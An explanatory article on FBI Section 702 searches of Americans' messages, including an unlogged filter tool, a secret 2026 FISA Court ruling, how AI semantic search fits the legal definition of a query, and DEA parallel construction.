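Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff were now failing to run searches they should run and might miss a threat. They blamed the paperwork, tiredness with audits and fear of punishment, which some staff called "FISA jail". Approval to search for a politician or journalist could take weeks or months.

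No one has analysed why the number of searches fell, and none of the interviewed staff who run searches said they were personally reluctant to do so. The steepest fall, after 2021, is also weak evidence that staff became less vigilant. The FISA Court thought the only apparent explanation for the first drop was that staff now had to choose to search Section 702 data. Staff therefore probably ran many of the earlier searches of that data unintentionally.

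The later drop, from 57,094 to 5,518, is harder to dismiss. Staff had been opting in for more than a year, so most of the lost searches were presumably deliberate. Some may have been useless or improper, and others worthwhile. The number of successful searches stayed flat in 2025, which suggests that the extra searches were not turning up many more messages, but it cannot show what agents would have found in searches they didn't run.

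### How the filtering tool got around the rules

Everything so far concerns searches that the FBI's software recognised as searches. Until early 2025, the main system for searching Section 702 data also had what the FBI called an advanced filter function. For an agent looking at the Istanbul supplier's messages, it worked roughly like this:

1. The agent selected a case file, or the email address or phone number of a target. Here the agent selects the supplier's email address.
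2. The tool listed the "participants", meaning the people who had been in contact with that address. If the agent used the drop-down menu, it also gave the number of times each one appeared.
3. The agent selected Dana from the list, and the tool brought up Dana's messages with the supplier.

Because the agent selected Dana from the list, the system didn't require the written reason or the lawyer's approval. It would have required both, and kept a record of them, if the agent had typed Dana's address into the search box and marked it as a U.S. person's.

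When an agent chose a participant, the system treated the choice as a way of sorting results the agent already had. The National Security Division eventually decided that it was a new search of the raw data, with the participant's account as the search term. Because the system did not register a search, it did not ask for a reason or an approval, and it kept no log. ODNI therefore could not count these searches, and the auditors, who worked from logged U.S. person queries, could not check them. It is harder to say whether software that sifts messages without anyone choosing a name is also searching.

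The auditors, who are lawyers from the division, have no access to the FBI system, but they sometimes watch staff use it during office visits and training. They discovered the filter this way in about August 2024 and told the FISA Court. After investigating for several months, the division had the FBI switch the filter off in early 2025.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of 18 March 2025 describes the episode. The division had no historical data to show whether the filter searches were lawful. The judge nevertheless approved another year of surveillance, finding that FBI compliance seemed to be improving. Of the 4,732 recorded U.S. person queries that auditors had checked since RISAA, only 31 had failed the query standard.

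The same opinion also covered failures caused by software rather than by an agent's decision. A coding error in a November 2020 update stopped the automatic deletion of some emails and chats, so the FBI kept 72,391,011 items too long, some of them from Section 702. An automatic alert also marked some messages as empty when they were not, which may have made the system keep them longer than the rules allow. The FBI could not say how many messages were affected because it could not tell which marks the alert had made. The judge thought this second problem was unlikely to have intruded much on anyone's privacy.

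Later in 2025 the FBI rebuilt the filter so that it logs each search and asks the usual questions. The FBI turned it back on after the division approved the new version.

### How much the missing searches matter

The National Security Division argued that if the agent's original search was lawful, most of the filter searches that followed probably met the query standard too, because each was narrower than the first. That is only partly convincing, because narrowing a lawful search can remove the reason to expect foreign intelligence from it. A search of the supplier's messages is likely to find foreign intelligence because analysts suspect that he brokers weapons parts. A search that picks out only Dana's messages may return nothing but emails about chairs, and the agent may have had no reason to expect anything else.

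Even a filter search that met the standard probably broke other rules if it picked out an American, because nobody had approved it or written down a reason. The Inspector General's figure of 98.6 percent compliance covers only searches that the system recorded. If FBI staff had used the filter to pick out Americans 1,000 times during the review year, counting those searches as violations would have raised the share that broke the rules from 1.4 percent to about 11 percent. The 1,000 is an invented number, but it is less than one use for each of the at least 1,500 people who searched Section 702 data that year.

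The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes that the reported rise in compliance can't be taken at face value. That is right about the exact rate, but the broader finding that the FBI has stopped searching for Americans en masse is better supported. The filter could show an agent only people who had been in contact with a target, so nobody could have used it to look up 19,000 campaign donors or everyone arrested at a protest unless all of them had been in contact with foreign targets. But it could have hidden many smaller intrusions on people like Dana, including the searches most useful to a criminal investigator. The division acknowledged that some filter searches might have been for politicians or journalists, or solely for evidence of a crime, though it found no sign that any were.

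The Inspector General's report describes the filter near the end, as a technical problem with the database. It gives the compliance rate much earlier and never adjusts it for the missing searches. Nobody could have calculated a corrected rate, but a warning beside the original would have helped.

### The ruling that the government has not released

On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court ruled on the programme again, in an opinion that is still secret. Outsiders know about it only from press reports and from politicians who have read it. The judge objected to filtering tools that intelligence agencies use to find people who have communicated with targets. The agencies must "re-engineer the filter tools", according to administration talking points obtained by the New York Times and quoted in The American Prospect (2026). The judge still approved another year of surveillance, and the programme now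 runs under that approval.

Accounts of how bad the problem was differ. The Brennan Center, relying on the Times and the Washington Post, reports that the FBI used a second, similar tool after the first went offline, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA had similar tools. If so, the 2025 count of 7,413 searches is also too low, and the Inspector General's finding may not hold for the months after the review. The Washington Times (2026) gives a milder account, quoting wording that the proposed approach "could present deficiencies". That sounds like a judgement on a plan, while the Brennan Center describes violations that had already happened. Wyden (2026), who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee and has read the opinion, told colleagues in June that it "describes serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He put the details in a classified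 letter that only senators and cleared staff could read.

The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, had asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May so that senators could draw on it when debating Section 702. The administration refused, and the opinion was still classified when Section 702 lapsed in June.

The law gives the government 180 days to review significant FISA Court opinions and make them public. The time for this one ran out on 13 September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). The government did meet the deadline for the opinion of 18 March 2025, which included the account of the first filter. ODNI (2025) released it on 12 September that year, two days early.

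In October 2026 Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, accused the administration of breaking the law by withholding the ruling. They gave the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, until 6 November to explain the delay and name the officials responsible, according to VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act, also in October. ODNI failed to respond, and EPIC sued it in a federal court in Washington on 24 November.

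Nobody had reported a release by 5 December. If ODNI waits until 17 March 2027, the judge's approval will expire before the public can read the reasons for it.

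## When does an AI system's analysis count as a search of Americans' messages?

The FBI did not apply its safeguards to the filter because nobody had treated picking a name from a list as a "query". The safeguards for an analyst's question to a language model also depend on whether it counts as a query. Anyone who queries raw Section 702 data must meet the query standard and record a reason. If a search term identifies an American, the agency must also log the term, and FBI and NSA staff need approval before they run the search. These requirements do not apply to software that organises the data without querying it.

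### The rules attach to the search term

FISA defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" raw Section 702 communications of or concerning Americans. A term can be a name, an email address or an ordinary word. Agencies must keep a record of each U.S. person term their staff use, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted in its March 2025 opinion. These records show which Americans staff searched for, but not which Americans' messages they saw.

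Applying the rule at the query was reasonable when a search meant typing something into a box. The reasoning, according to CERL, a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, is that nobody knows what a message contains or who wrote it until a query extracts it from the database. On this view, Dana's emails to the Istanbul supplier are just stored data until an agent types in Dana's address.

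The FBI's *Section 702 Querying Procedures* (2024) do not count sorting search results by date or time as a new query. But according to an anonymous source quoted by Savage and Barnes (2026) in the New York Times, the FISA Court's unpublished March 2026 ruling held that filtering the results of a search about a foreigner to look for an American's messages is a query for Americans' information. The Justice Department appealed on 16 April, according to GDELT Cloud's *DOJ appeals court ruling limiting federal use of spy tool* (2026), an aggregator's summary of another Times story.

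Language models loosen the connection between a search term and the person whose messages it retrieves. An analyst can describe someone without naming them and get that person's messages. The software can also write dozens of search terms from one human question, or raise an alert about somebody when nobody has asked anything.

### From keyword index to written answer

Public descriptions of the agencies' tools are heavily redacted, so *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, uses web search engines as a stand-in. A traditional engine goes through every document once and builds a keyword index, which lists each word with the documents containing it. When someone searches for "chairs", the engine looks up the documents listed for that word, scores them and shows the best ones first.

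Suppose Dana wrote to the supplier, "Put the lower figure on the form again, like in March." A keyword search for "customs" or "fraud" would miss this message, but a semantic search could find it.

1. **Embedding.** When the message arrives, a language model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Real lists run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two, one for trade paperwork and one for family matters. Dana's email might become (0.8, 0.3), and an email about a cousin's wedding (0.1, 0.9).
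2. **Index.** The system stores each list with a pointer to its message.
3. **Retrieval.** An analyst asks who is understating the value of goods from Turkey, and the model converts the question in the same way, say to (0.9, 0.1). The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Dana's email scores 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, and the wedding email scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The system fetches the highest-scoring messages.
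4. **Ranking.** Another model compares the question with the text of each fetched message and puts them in order, often mixing in results from a keyword search.
5. **Summary.** A language model takes the top messages and writes an answer, which may name people.

The first two steps happen before anyone queries the system, and most of the legal argument concerns them. A keyword index stores words the writer used, but a language model could also store a conclusion about the writer. For example, it could store "importer arranges to undervalue shipment" beside Dana's email before anyone had a reason to look.

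### The court's line between processing and querying

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its procedures to say that "processing" data is not querying it. Processing covers any step needed to make raw messages intelligible, and any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" them. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* gives labelling and indexing as examples and notes that analysts often cannot search data until software has processed it.

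The definition of processing excludes two kinds of action. The first presents information for a person to inspect. The second "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention without a person inspecting anything.

FISA contains no exception for processing, so the FISA Court had to decide whether the NSA could create one. It approved the exception in April 2023. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* describes the court's reasoning. The court treated retrieval as an essential part of any query, and the whole process from search terms to retrieved message as a single act. Indexing a message retrieves nothing, so it isn't a query. The judge also considered what Congress was trying to protect, and concluded that Americans' privacy is at stake when someone inspects their information or when a person or machine uses it, but not when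 the information is only indexed.

The court did not limit this to human users. It warned that automated analysis could seriously harm an American even if no person read the messages, and gave the example of an algorithm that adds someone to a no-fly list.

On the Fourth Amendment, the judge weighed a strong government interest in foreign intelligence against an intrusion that seemed slight compared with human review, and thought that processing might even protect privacy. In the same opinion, the judge approved a classified NSA system that automatically extracts smaller datasets from the raw collection. Analysts still had to query these smaller sets, which were less likely to contain Americans' information.

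The question came up for the CIA in April 2024. ODNI (2024) described a new capability for processing Section 702 information more efficiently "in a manner that does not involve a query". The court wrote that it would "help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. The rest of the court's description is mostly redacted. According to the Texas note, the tool processes data when it arrives, analysts must choose to use it when they submit a query, and it returns only information related to their search terms.

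The CIA's procedures did not define processing, and the government did not propose adding a definition that year. The court still applied its 2023 reasoning, so for the CIA the exemption depends on the court's understanding of the word "query" rather than on the agency's own rules.

It is unclear whether these approvals cover language models. According to the Texas note, the CIA tool probably works like a search engine built on a language model. That is plausible, but the public facts fit an ordinary keyword index just as well, since it also processes data on arrival and does nothing more until someone searches. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, by writers who have worked in government, urged Congress to ask whether the FISA Court has a full description of every AI system in the Section 702 programme. The court's reasoning depends on those descriptions. If a judge believes that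 a tool only labels messages, but it also alerts analysts to some of them, the approval covers a function the judge did not consider.

Alerts also expose a gap between the definitions of processing and query. Suppose software shows an analyst the alert "Ohio importer appears to be undervaluing shipments." This is not processing, because the software has presented information for inspection. But a query requires terms, and nobody typed any, unless the instruction that told the software what to look for counts as one. The court accepted that automated retrieval can be a query, which supports treating the alert as one, but the statute's wording fits an unprompted alert poorly.

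### Does an index reveal anything before someone asks?

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes a general test, human observability, to explain the court's decisions. Under this test, the law should scrutinize an automated system more closely when the system makes protected information observable outside itself. Information that stays inside the system does not call for that scrutiny, whatever the software has done to it.

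The idea builds on the work of Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar who reads the Supreme Court's cases to mean that a search happens when information is exposed to human observation. Kerr leaves AI searches out of his analysis because it is so hard to see how the software reaches its results. The Texas note includes them, arguing that a court can ignore what happens inside the system and look at its output. It defines "observable" broadly enough to cover any effect a person can perceive, such as being added to a no-fly list, even if nobody reads the messages that led to it.

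Suppose an agency had a language model write a one-line summary of every message in its Section 702 data, including Dana's. Under the test, nothing has happened to Dana. In one sense that is right, because no official has learned anything new, and if someone deleted the summaries that night, Dana would have lost nothing.

Such an index does much of an investigator's work in advance. If the model wrote "possible customs fraud" beside an innocent email, a later search about smuggling would return it, and the analyst would start with an accusation. The analyst's written reason would cover that search but not the earlier instruction to label messages, which applied to everyone and needed no facts about anyone. An instruction to mark every message that seems to show its writer breaking the law comes close to a standing search of everybody's mail, with the results stored for later. The wording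 of the NSA's definition of processing seems to allow this, though no public document shows that any agency has done it. The observability test would apply only when someone looked at the stored results.

Now suppose an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, goes through the supplier's mail overnight. It finds Dana's email and adds the container's number to a customs inspection list. No person reads the email, and the customs officer sees only the container number.

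The NSA's second exclusion covers this case because the agent put the information to investigative use, and the observability test covers it because the entry on the list is a visible effect. Some scholars would say that nobody's privacy has suffered. Matthew Tokson argues that a violation requires exposure to another person who can judge us, and Richard Posner, then a federal judge, wrote in 2005 that machines cannot invade privacy by themselves. The court's approach seems better here, because the officer opens Dana's container whether a person or a program read the email.

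The test works less well for messages that the agent examined but did not use. If it examined 5,000 emails and listed one container, it produced one observable effect. But if a detective had read 5,000 letters and acted on one, few people would say that the detective had searched only one letter. One answer is that a detective remembers the other 4,999 letters, while software doesn't have to retain what it reads. However, some agents keep notes from one task to the next. A note about Dana could shape a tip a month later, and the log would show no new retrieval.

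The Texas note predicts that the querying rules will keep AI out of this last stage. An analyst must give facts to justify a search before making it, and the note doubts that current AI can do so without first looking at the protected data. That seems wrong, because a model with access to an ordinary case file could write a specific, plausible reason in seconds without reading any intercepted messages. It could also write one for almost any search, and a reviewer would have to work out whether the facts were true and who was vouching for them. If people are to stay responsible for searches, a rule will have to require it, because technical limits won't stop AI from writing the justifications.

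### One question, 200 messages

In a hypothetical case, an analyst who studies arms brokers types one question that names nobody: "Who is helping to ship weapons parts out of Turkey as household goods?" The system retrieves the 200 closest messages, a ranking model cuts them to 40, and a language model writes a one-page summary of those. Twelve of the 40 each involve a different American, one of whom is Dana.

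How many U.S. person queries did the analyst make?

Under one reading, the analysis involves no U.S. person query, because the analyst's question contains no term that identifies an American. The question is still a query, so the analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose and must record a reason, but nobody has to approve it first and it doesn't go into the log of U.S. person terms. This reading is closest to the text of the rules and treats the question like an older search by topic. Someone who searches for "chairs" today can also get Americans' emails without making a U.S. person query. Auditors who work from the log of U.S. person queries would not see the analyst's question.

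The court's 2023 view that everything from the terms to the retrieval is a single act supports counting the question as one search. Because the question brought back Americans' messages, an agency could class it as a U.S. person query. But nobody can know that the results include Americans' messages until the system has run the search. The system would have to retrieve the results, pick out Americans' messages and withhold them until someone approved the search, much as the FBI's software once hid messages until the user gave a reason. One reason would then cover twelve people, which was also the weakness of the FBI's batch jobs.

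The strongest support for counting **twelve** queries is the reported 2026 ruling. If picking an American's messages out of a larger set of results is a query, the system did that twelve times. The comparison is not exact, because an analyst who uses the filter is looking for a person, while the software selected messages by topic and some of them involved Americans. The ruling would clearly apply if the summary mentioned an Ohio importer and the analyst then clicked to see everything else that person wrote. That would be a query about Dana, even if the analyst never typed Dana's name.

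Counting the analysis as twelve searches would also require specific facts about each of twelve people the analyst has never heard of. Those facts are in the messages, which the analyst is not yet allowed to read. The person who gives approval could read them before deciding, but then one more official would be reading Americans' messages.

| Reading | Approval at the FBI or NSA | What the U.S. person log holds | Total if analysts ask 1,000 such questions |
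|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not required | Nothing | 0 |
| One | One, after retrieval but before anyone sees the Americans' messages | The question | 1,000 |
| Twelve | Twelve, each with its own facts | Twelve entries | 12,000 |

For comparison, the FBI reported 7,413 U.S. person queries in all of 2025. At the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which do not have the same approval rule, the choice would mainly affect what gets logged.

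An agency might argue that cutting 200 messages to 40 is only sorting, which the FBI's rules exempt. But the exemption describes sorting information "actually returned to a system user", and the analyst never received the 200. The ranking model processed the 160 messages it discarded. If Americans appeared in them at the same rate, 48 would involve Americans, and those messages aren't counted under any of the three readings.

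The rule against overly broad terms also works differently for semantic search. An analyst who searches for too common a word may get 90,000 results and can see the mistake. The semantic system returns 200 messages for any question, good or bad, because it is set to return that many. The breadth of a search depends on that setting and on how close a match has to be, and neither appears in the analyst's query.

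The number of queries could also matter in court. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York reasoned that each U.S. person query is a separate Fourth Amendment event that must be reasonable in its own right. The FISA Court disagrees and considers whether the procedures as a whole are reasonable. A judge who followed the New York court would have to decide whether the analyst's question was zero, one or twelve queries, and a log that records only terms would be little help.

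### Do the older safeguards still work?

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argues in Just Security that language models weaken the limits on querying Americans' messages, keeping them and naming Americans in reports. She writes that a model can generate and refine its own search terms or have an agent run them, and concludes that it can in effect get around the limits on accessing particular Americans' information by accessing everyone's.

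The statute does not say that a human must use the search terms, so if an AI agent enters Dana's email address, that is a U.S. person query and the system can log it. Her point about access to everyone's information is too broad, since a keyword index also covers everybody's messages. Her argument is stronger for searches like the one above, which can single out an American when neither the analyst nor the software has used an identifying term.

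Masking, the practice of replacing Americans' names in reports, looks more vulnerable. An official who wants a name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request and its decision. Patel argues that a model given a set of reports could work out who the person is. If one report mentions an Ohio importer and another mentions Turkish chairs, few people may fit both. A patient analyst could do the same, but software can do it across thousands of reports as a by-product of another task, without anyone filing a request. The querying rules don't apply because they cover raw data, not finished reports. The guess may also be wrong, which would lead an agency to investigate someone who never appeared in the intelligence.

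Agencies generally have to delete Americans' unreviewed information after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that keeping it serves a foreign intelligence need. Patel expects models to draft so many of these justifications that the official's signature will mean little. She also thinks analysts may keep more material in the hope that a model will later find connections in it. She offers no evidence that either has happened, but agencies do have an incentive to keep messages, because storage is cheap and deleting the wrong one could look terrible after an attack. The observability test also misses this kind of harm. If an agency keeps Dana's email for ten years instead of five because of a model's label, Dana notices nothing, but more analysts have a chance to find it.

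The main reply, which the FISA Court accepted in 2023, is that software sorting messages intrudes less than a person reading them. Bruce Boyden, another legal scholar, goes further, arguing that a computer is at most a tool people use to spy on one another. For most Americans in the data, this is a good argument. If the ranking model filters out an email about a wedding, no analyst reads it, and the couple are better off than if someone had gone through the messages by hand.

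The argument is much weaker for the twelve, because an analyst working by hand might never have found them. Each question may expose fewer irrelevant messages than before, but asking one also takes less effort, so the total intrusion depends on how many questions analysts ask. On the narrowest reading, the published counts of U.S. person queries would include none of these questions.

Patel wants Congress to make agencies show that the limits on retention, masking and querying still work when these models are in use. For querying, an agency could do that without revealing any intelligence by planting messages from twelve fictional Americans in a test database, asking a question that names none of them, and publishing what the log recorded.

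## How does parallel construction hide where a lead came from?

In parallel construction, investigators use ordinary means to find evidence of something they already know, and leave out how they came to know it. In the earlier example, the FBI agent read Dana's email and phoned a customs office, and the officers who opened the container found the false value for themselves. If prosecutors then tell the court that the case began with a cargo inspection, the government has used parallel construction.

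A detective can check an anonymous call without controversy, so the dispute over parallel construction is mostly about what investigators leave out. Human Rights Watch's 2018 study *Dark Side*, which draws on records from 95 court cases and on 24 interviews, uses the term only for deliberate efforts to conceal where evidence came from by creating another explanation for its origin.

### A tip, a traffic stop and a case file

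The best-known account concerns the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal police agency for drug crime. Its Special Operations Division, created in 1994 to fight Latin American cartels, brings together about two dozen agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. In August 2013 the Reuters reporters Shiffman and Cooke described how the division sent agents tips from overseas NSA intercepts, informants, foreign governments and domestic wiretaps. A former federal agent told them how a tip became a case:

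1. The division told the agent only which truck stop to watch, when to be there and which vehicle to expect.
2. The agent asked the state police to find an excuse to stop it.
3. The police stopped the vehicle and had a drug dog search it.
4. After the arrest, agents pretended that the investigation had begun with the traffic stop.

DEA training material instructed agents to leave the division out of their reports, sworn statements, testimony and discussions with prosecutors. In one Florida case, a DEA agent told a federal prosecutor that an informant had started the investigation of an American. When the prosecutor pressed for details, a supervisor admitted that the tip had come through the division from an NSA intercept. The prosecutor lost confidence in the investigation and never filed charges. A senior DEA official told Reuters that the agent should not have misled the prosecutor.

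The DEA's Special Operations Division was already publicly known when Reuters reported on it, as emptywheel's *About the Reuters DEA Special Operations Division Story* pointed out at the time. The Reuters article was news because it revealed how agents used the division's tips.

A traffic stop is a convenient way to give a case a new starting point because police need little to justify one. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer who sees a traffic violation may stop the car, whatever the officer's real motive, and most drivers commit a violation before long. Police call stops used to hide a lead's source "wall stops" or "whisper stops". Human Rights Watch found dozens of published court opinions about them, the earliest concerning stops in 1985. In one elaborate case, the government hid DEA surveillance by staging a traffic accident, a theft of the suspect's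 car and a high-speed chase. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the ruse was legal.

Software can now supply the tip that leads to a traffic stop. Associated Press' *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025) describes a Border Patrol network of cameras that record number plates and an algorithm that flags cars with a suspicious-looking starting point, destination or route. Federal agents may then alert local police, who stop the driver for speeding, failing to signal or having the wrong window tint. The tips travel by group chat, text or WhatsApp, and the agency has avoided documenting the programme in legal filings, according to the San Antonio Observer. In September 2026 Military.com reported that a Homeland Security programme also analyses Americans' finances to choose drivers for traffic stops (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's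 *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*).

A car that an algorithm flags from its number plate reaches the police by much the same route as the division's truck, although the plate was read on a public road and not taken from an intelligence intercept. If the officer's report mentions only window tint, neither the driver nor a judge has any reason to ask how often the algorithm is wrong.

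### How common is it?

A senior DEA official told Reuters that agents used parallel construction every day. Robert Litt, the former top lawyer at ODNI, told Human Rights Watch he was confident it occurred in only a small minority of criminal cases. Both could be right, because the country has so many criminal cases that daily use could still involve only a small minority of them.

Nobody can count how often parallel construction is used. The DEA does not track what agents do with tips from its Special Operations Division. Most drug defendants plead guilty before they would ask to see the evidence, and agents told Shiffman and Cooke that prosecutors sometimes dropped charges to avoid exposing the division. Published court opinions cover only the cases where the lead's true source came out.

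Drivers stopped with nothing illegal in the car are the hardest to count, because they never appear in a criminal case. One agent guessed that 60 percent of the division's tips were accurate. If that is roughly right, some drivers were stopped because of a mistaken tip and let go with a warning about their tail lights.

### What the DEA collected, and what it told agents to do

The Justice Department's Inspector General began looking at the DEA's bulk data in 2013 and published *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* in 2019. The work took years partly because the DEA withheld or delayed documents until about 2015. An administrative subpoena lets the DEA demand records "relevant or material" to a drug investigation without asking a judge.

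The review covers three programmes, none of which held the content of calls.

| Programme | What the records showed | Who searched them | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phone records, 1993 to 2013 | Calls from the United States to countries that the DEA linked to drugs | The DEA | Suspended in August 2013; since 2014 a phone company has searched its own records for numbers the DEA supplies |
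| Purchase records, 2008 to 2013 | Everyone who bought a particular product from selected sellers (the public version hides which product) | The DEA, which compared buyers with police databases | The DEA stopped collecting but kept the data |
| Hemisphere, from 2007 | Billions of calls over more than 15 years | A phone company, for police who sent a subpoena | Still running when the review came out |

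In the two programmes that ended in 2013, the DEA demanded everyone's records, then looked for suspects. The Inspector General found that neither the DEA nor the Justice Department had properly analysed whether the law allowed this. Agencies had also used both collections in cases with no apparent link to drugs. The DEA credited the purchase records, which covered tens of thousands of buyers, with at most 131 arrests.

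Under Hemisphere, the company kept the records, and agents needed a subpoena for each investigation. The company's name is redacted in the review by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, but press reports since 2013 have identified it as AT&T. The office reissued the review on 11 March 2025 with much more of the Hemisphere chapter visible, after congressional committees had asked whether the DEA was right to keep it secret.

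A White House drug office paid for Hemisphere through grants, and the DEA, the FBI, Homeland Security and state and local police could all use it. For a phone number, the company typically listed every number in contact with it over the previous 90 days, with dates and call lengths. It could add the numbers the person dialled most and the city or state of some mobile calls. It usually answered within 48 hours, while other companies took one to three months. The company also sold an "advanced" analysis, but the public version still conceals most of what that did.

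Instructors told police to treat Hemisphere as a "pointer" and to keep its results out of official files and court documents. Suppose Hemisphere shows that a known dealer often calls a number nobody had noticed. The agent sends an ordinary subpoena to the phone company that serves the new number, gets the same calls back, and puts those records in the file. The subpoena can also fill gaps, because Hemisphere did not hold every call. But anyone who reads the file will think the agent found the number some other way.

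Agents who used the DEA's own phone records received similar instructions. In 2007 the DEA assured Congress that it kept a detailed audit trail of every search of those records. The collection ran for two decades, and the DEA never audited it. When audits of its replacement began in 2016, they mainly confirmed that agents had picked a reason from a drop-down menu.

### Acceptable on one condition

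The Inspector General concluded that there is "nothing inherently inappropriate" about parallel construction. The office compared it to confirming a confidential tip by conventional means. An agent seeking a warrant does not have to disclose everything the police know, and evidence from a lawful subpoena doesn't become improper just because the government already had the information lawfully.

Parallel construction must not stop prosecutors from working out what they must disclose to the defence. Prosecutors have a duty to search the files of the agents on their case for that material, and they can't do so if the agents hide a source from them. The Inspector General found that DEA training material barred agents from sharing the products of the phone-records programme with prosecutors at all. This may have been because many prosecutors lack the security clearance to see them.

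If disclosing information would do irreparable damage to a secret programme, the government can ask the judge for a protective order, drop the charges that depend on the information, or drop the whole case. The Inspector General did not accept that the government could instead say nothing.

The DEA said it did not use parallel construction to hide information from prosecutors. The reviewers found the technique acceptable in principle on that condition, but they did not check whether agents met it in practice, because they considered this beyond the scope of their work. Supporters of the technique tend to quote the finding without mentioning that the condition was not checked.

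The DEA and the Justice Department agreed to all 16 recommendations, most of which concern the programmes' legal basis and paperwork. Under the recommendations, the DEA should write a rigorous legal analysis before starting any new bulk collection, settle what the law allows with Hemisphere, and decide when to delete the purchase records. It should also require agents to give specific facts when they request phone analysis, and trace a sample of requests back to the case files.

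Only two recommendations deal directly with parallel construction. One is that the Deputy Attorney General's office should review the DEA's policies to make sure they don't conflict with disclosure duties. The other is that training should state that parallel construction is no substitute for disclosure. The 2025 version restores text that was previously hidden, but it doesn't report whether anyone finished the review.

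### Other places a drug tip can come from

The Special Operations Division hands out tips one at a time, but the NSA also built ICREACH, which let other agencies search for themselves. In 2014, The Intercept published documents about ICREACH that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. They describe a search engine built to share more than 850 billion records of calls, emails, internet chats and phone locations with over 1,000 analysts at 23 agencies. The records cover who contacted whom and when, but not what they wrote or said. Planning papers listed the DEA and the FBI as key participants. The documents are good evidence that drug investigators had access to the NSA's records, but The Intercept did not identify a prosecution that began with an ICREACH search.

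Section 702 became a more direct source of drug intelligence in 2025. The FISA Court refused the government's first request for a counternarcotics certification on 20 February and approved a new one on 9 April (Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*). According to ODNI, while the request was pending, the court appointed outside advisers to consider how the government's reading of the law on drugs might affect its other Section 702 surveillance.

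Because the FBI can't search the raw messages collected under this certification, drug intelligence from it has to reach investigators mainly as reports and tips, which are what parallel construction starts from. It is reasonable to infer that some of those tips will lead to traffic stops, but no public record shows that any have, or how many reports the NSA has sent.

### Why a judge needs to see the first step

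American judges enforce the limits on searches mainly by excluding evidence. If police search illegally, prosecutors generally cannot use what they found or anything it led them to. Lawyers call that later evidence the "fruit of the poisonous tree". If officers break into a flat without a warrant, take a key and open a locker with it, prosecutors generally cannot use the key or the contents of the locker. The Supreme Court says exclusion is meant to deter police from breaking the rules.

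Courts make three exceptions that matter here.

- **Independent source.** Police may use evidence that they also obtained lawfully, in a way that owed nothing to the illegal search. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents illegally entered a warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, left, and came back with a warrant that did not mention the visit. The Supreme Court held that the marijuana could be admissible, but only if what the agents saw had not prompted them to seek the warrant. It sent the case back for a judge to find out.
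- **Inevitable discovery.** Evidence is admissible if police would have found it anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective improperly got a murder suspect to reveal where the victim's body was, while 200 volunteers were already searching nearby and would have reached it.
- **Attenuation.** The link between the illegal act and the evidence may be so remote, or so much may have happened in between, that excluding the evidence would serve little purpose.

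All three depend on how the police got from one step to the next. Suppose the tip about the truck came from illegal surveillance. The stop is lawful under *Whren*, but the Court in that case did not consider police who were looking for a vehicle because of illegal surveillance. The judge would need to know whether the surveillance broke the law, whether anyone would have stopped the truck without it, and what happened between the surveillance and the discovery of the drugs. According to the former agent, the police were looking for that truck only because of the tip, so the stop was not independent of it. But if the case file begins with the stop, the judge sees only the speeding, the dog search and the drugs.

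Defendants can challenge the source of a lead in court when they know about it, as in *United States v. Hassanshahi*. A source had given Homeland Security investigators the phone number of an Iranian who wanted to buy electrical equipment. A search of the DEA's bulk phone records for calls to that number turned up a number belonging to Hassanshahi, and investigators later found evidence on his laptop. Hassanshahi argued that the DEA could not use records it had demanded for drug cases to enforce a trade embargo. In 2014 and 2015 the judge ruled against him, finding the laptop evidence far enough removed from the phone search to be admissible, without deciding whether the DEA's collection was lawful.

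When the first step stays hidden, government lawyers apply the exceptions themselves. In 2017 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that the government uses them to decide whether evidence "derives from" Section 702, and so whether it must notify the defendant. In a 2013 drug case in California, *United States v. Lara*, a prosecutor told the judge that a legal search after an illegal one came under the independent source doctrine and gave no cause for concern. The judge had just called it a potential fruit of the poisonous tree. Under *Murray* the answer depends on why the police made the legal search, which is exactly what a judge has to ask. (Human Rights Watch quotes the whole exchange, in which the judge also says of hiding how the government got its information, "I think that's wrong.")

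Prosecutors can also reveal a hidden tip when it helps them. Many courts treat facts known to one officer as known to others on the same investigation. If a defendant shows that the patrol officer had too little reason to prolong the stop, prosecutors may be able to keep the evidence admissible by revealing what the DEA knew. They have no such incentive when the stop looks sound, so the published cases probably include too many weak stops and too few sources that the government was determined to protect.

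### The case for secrecy

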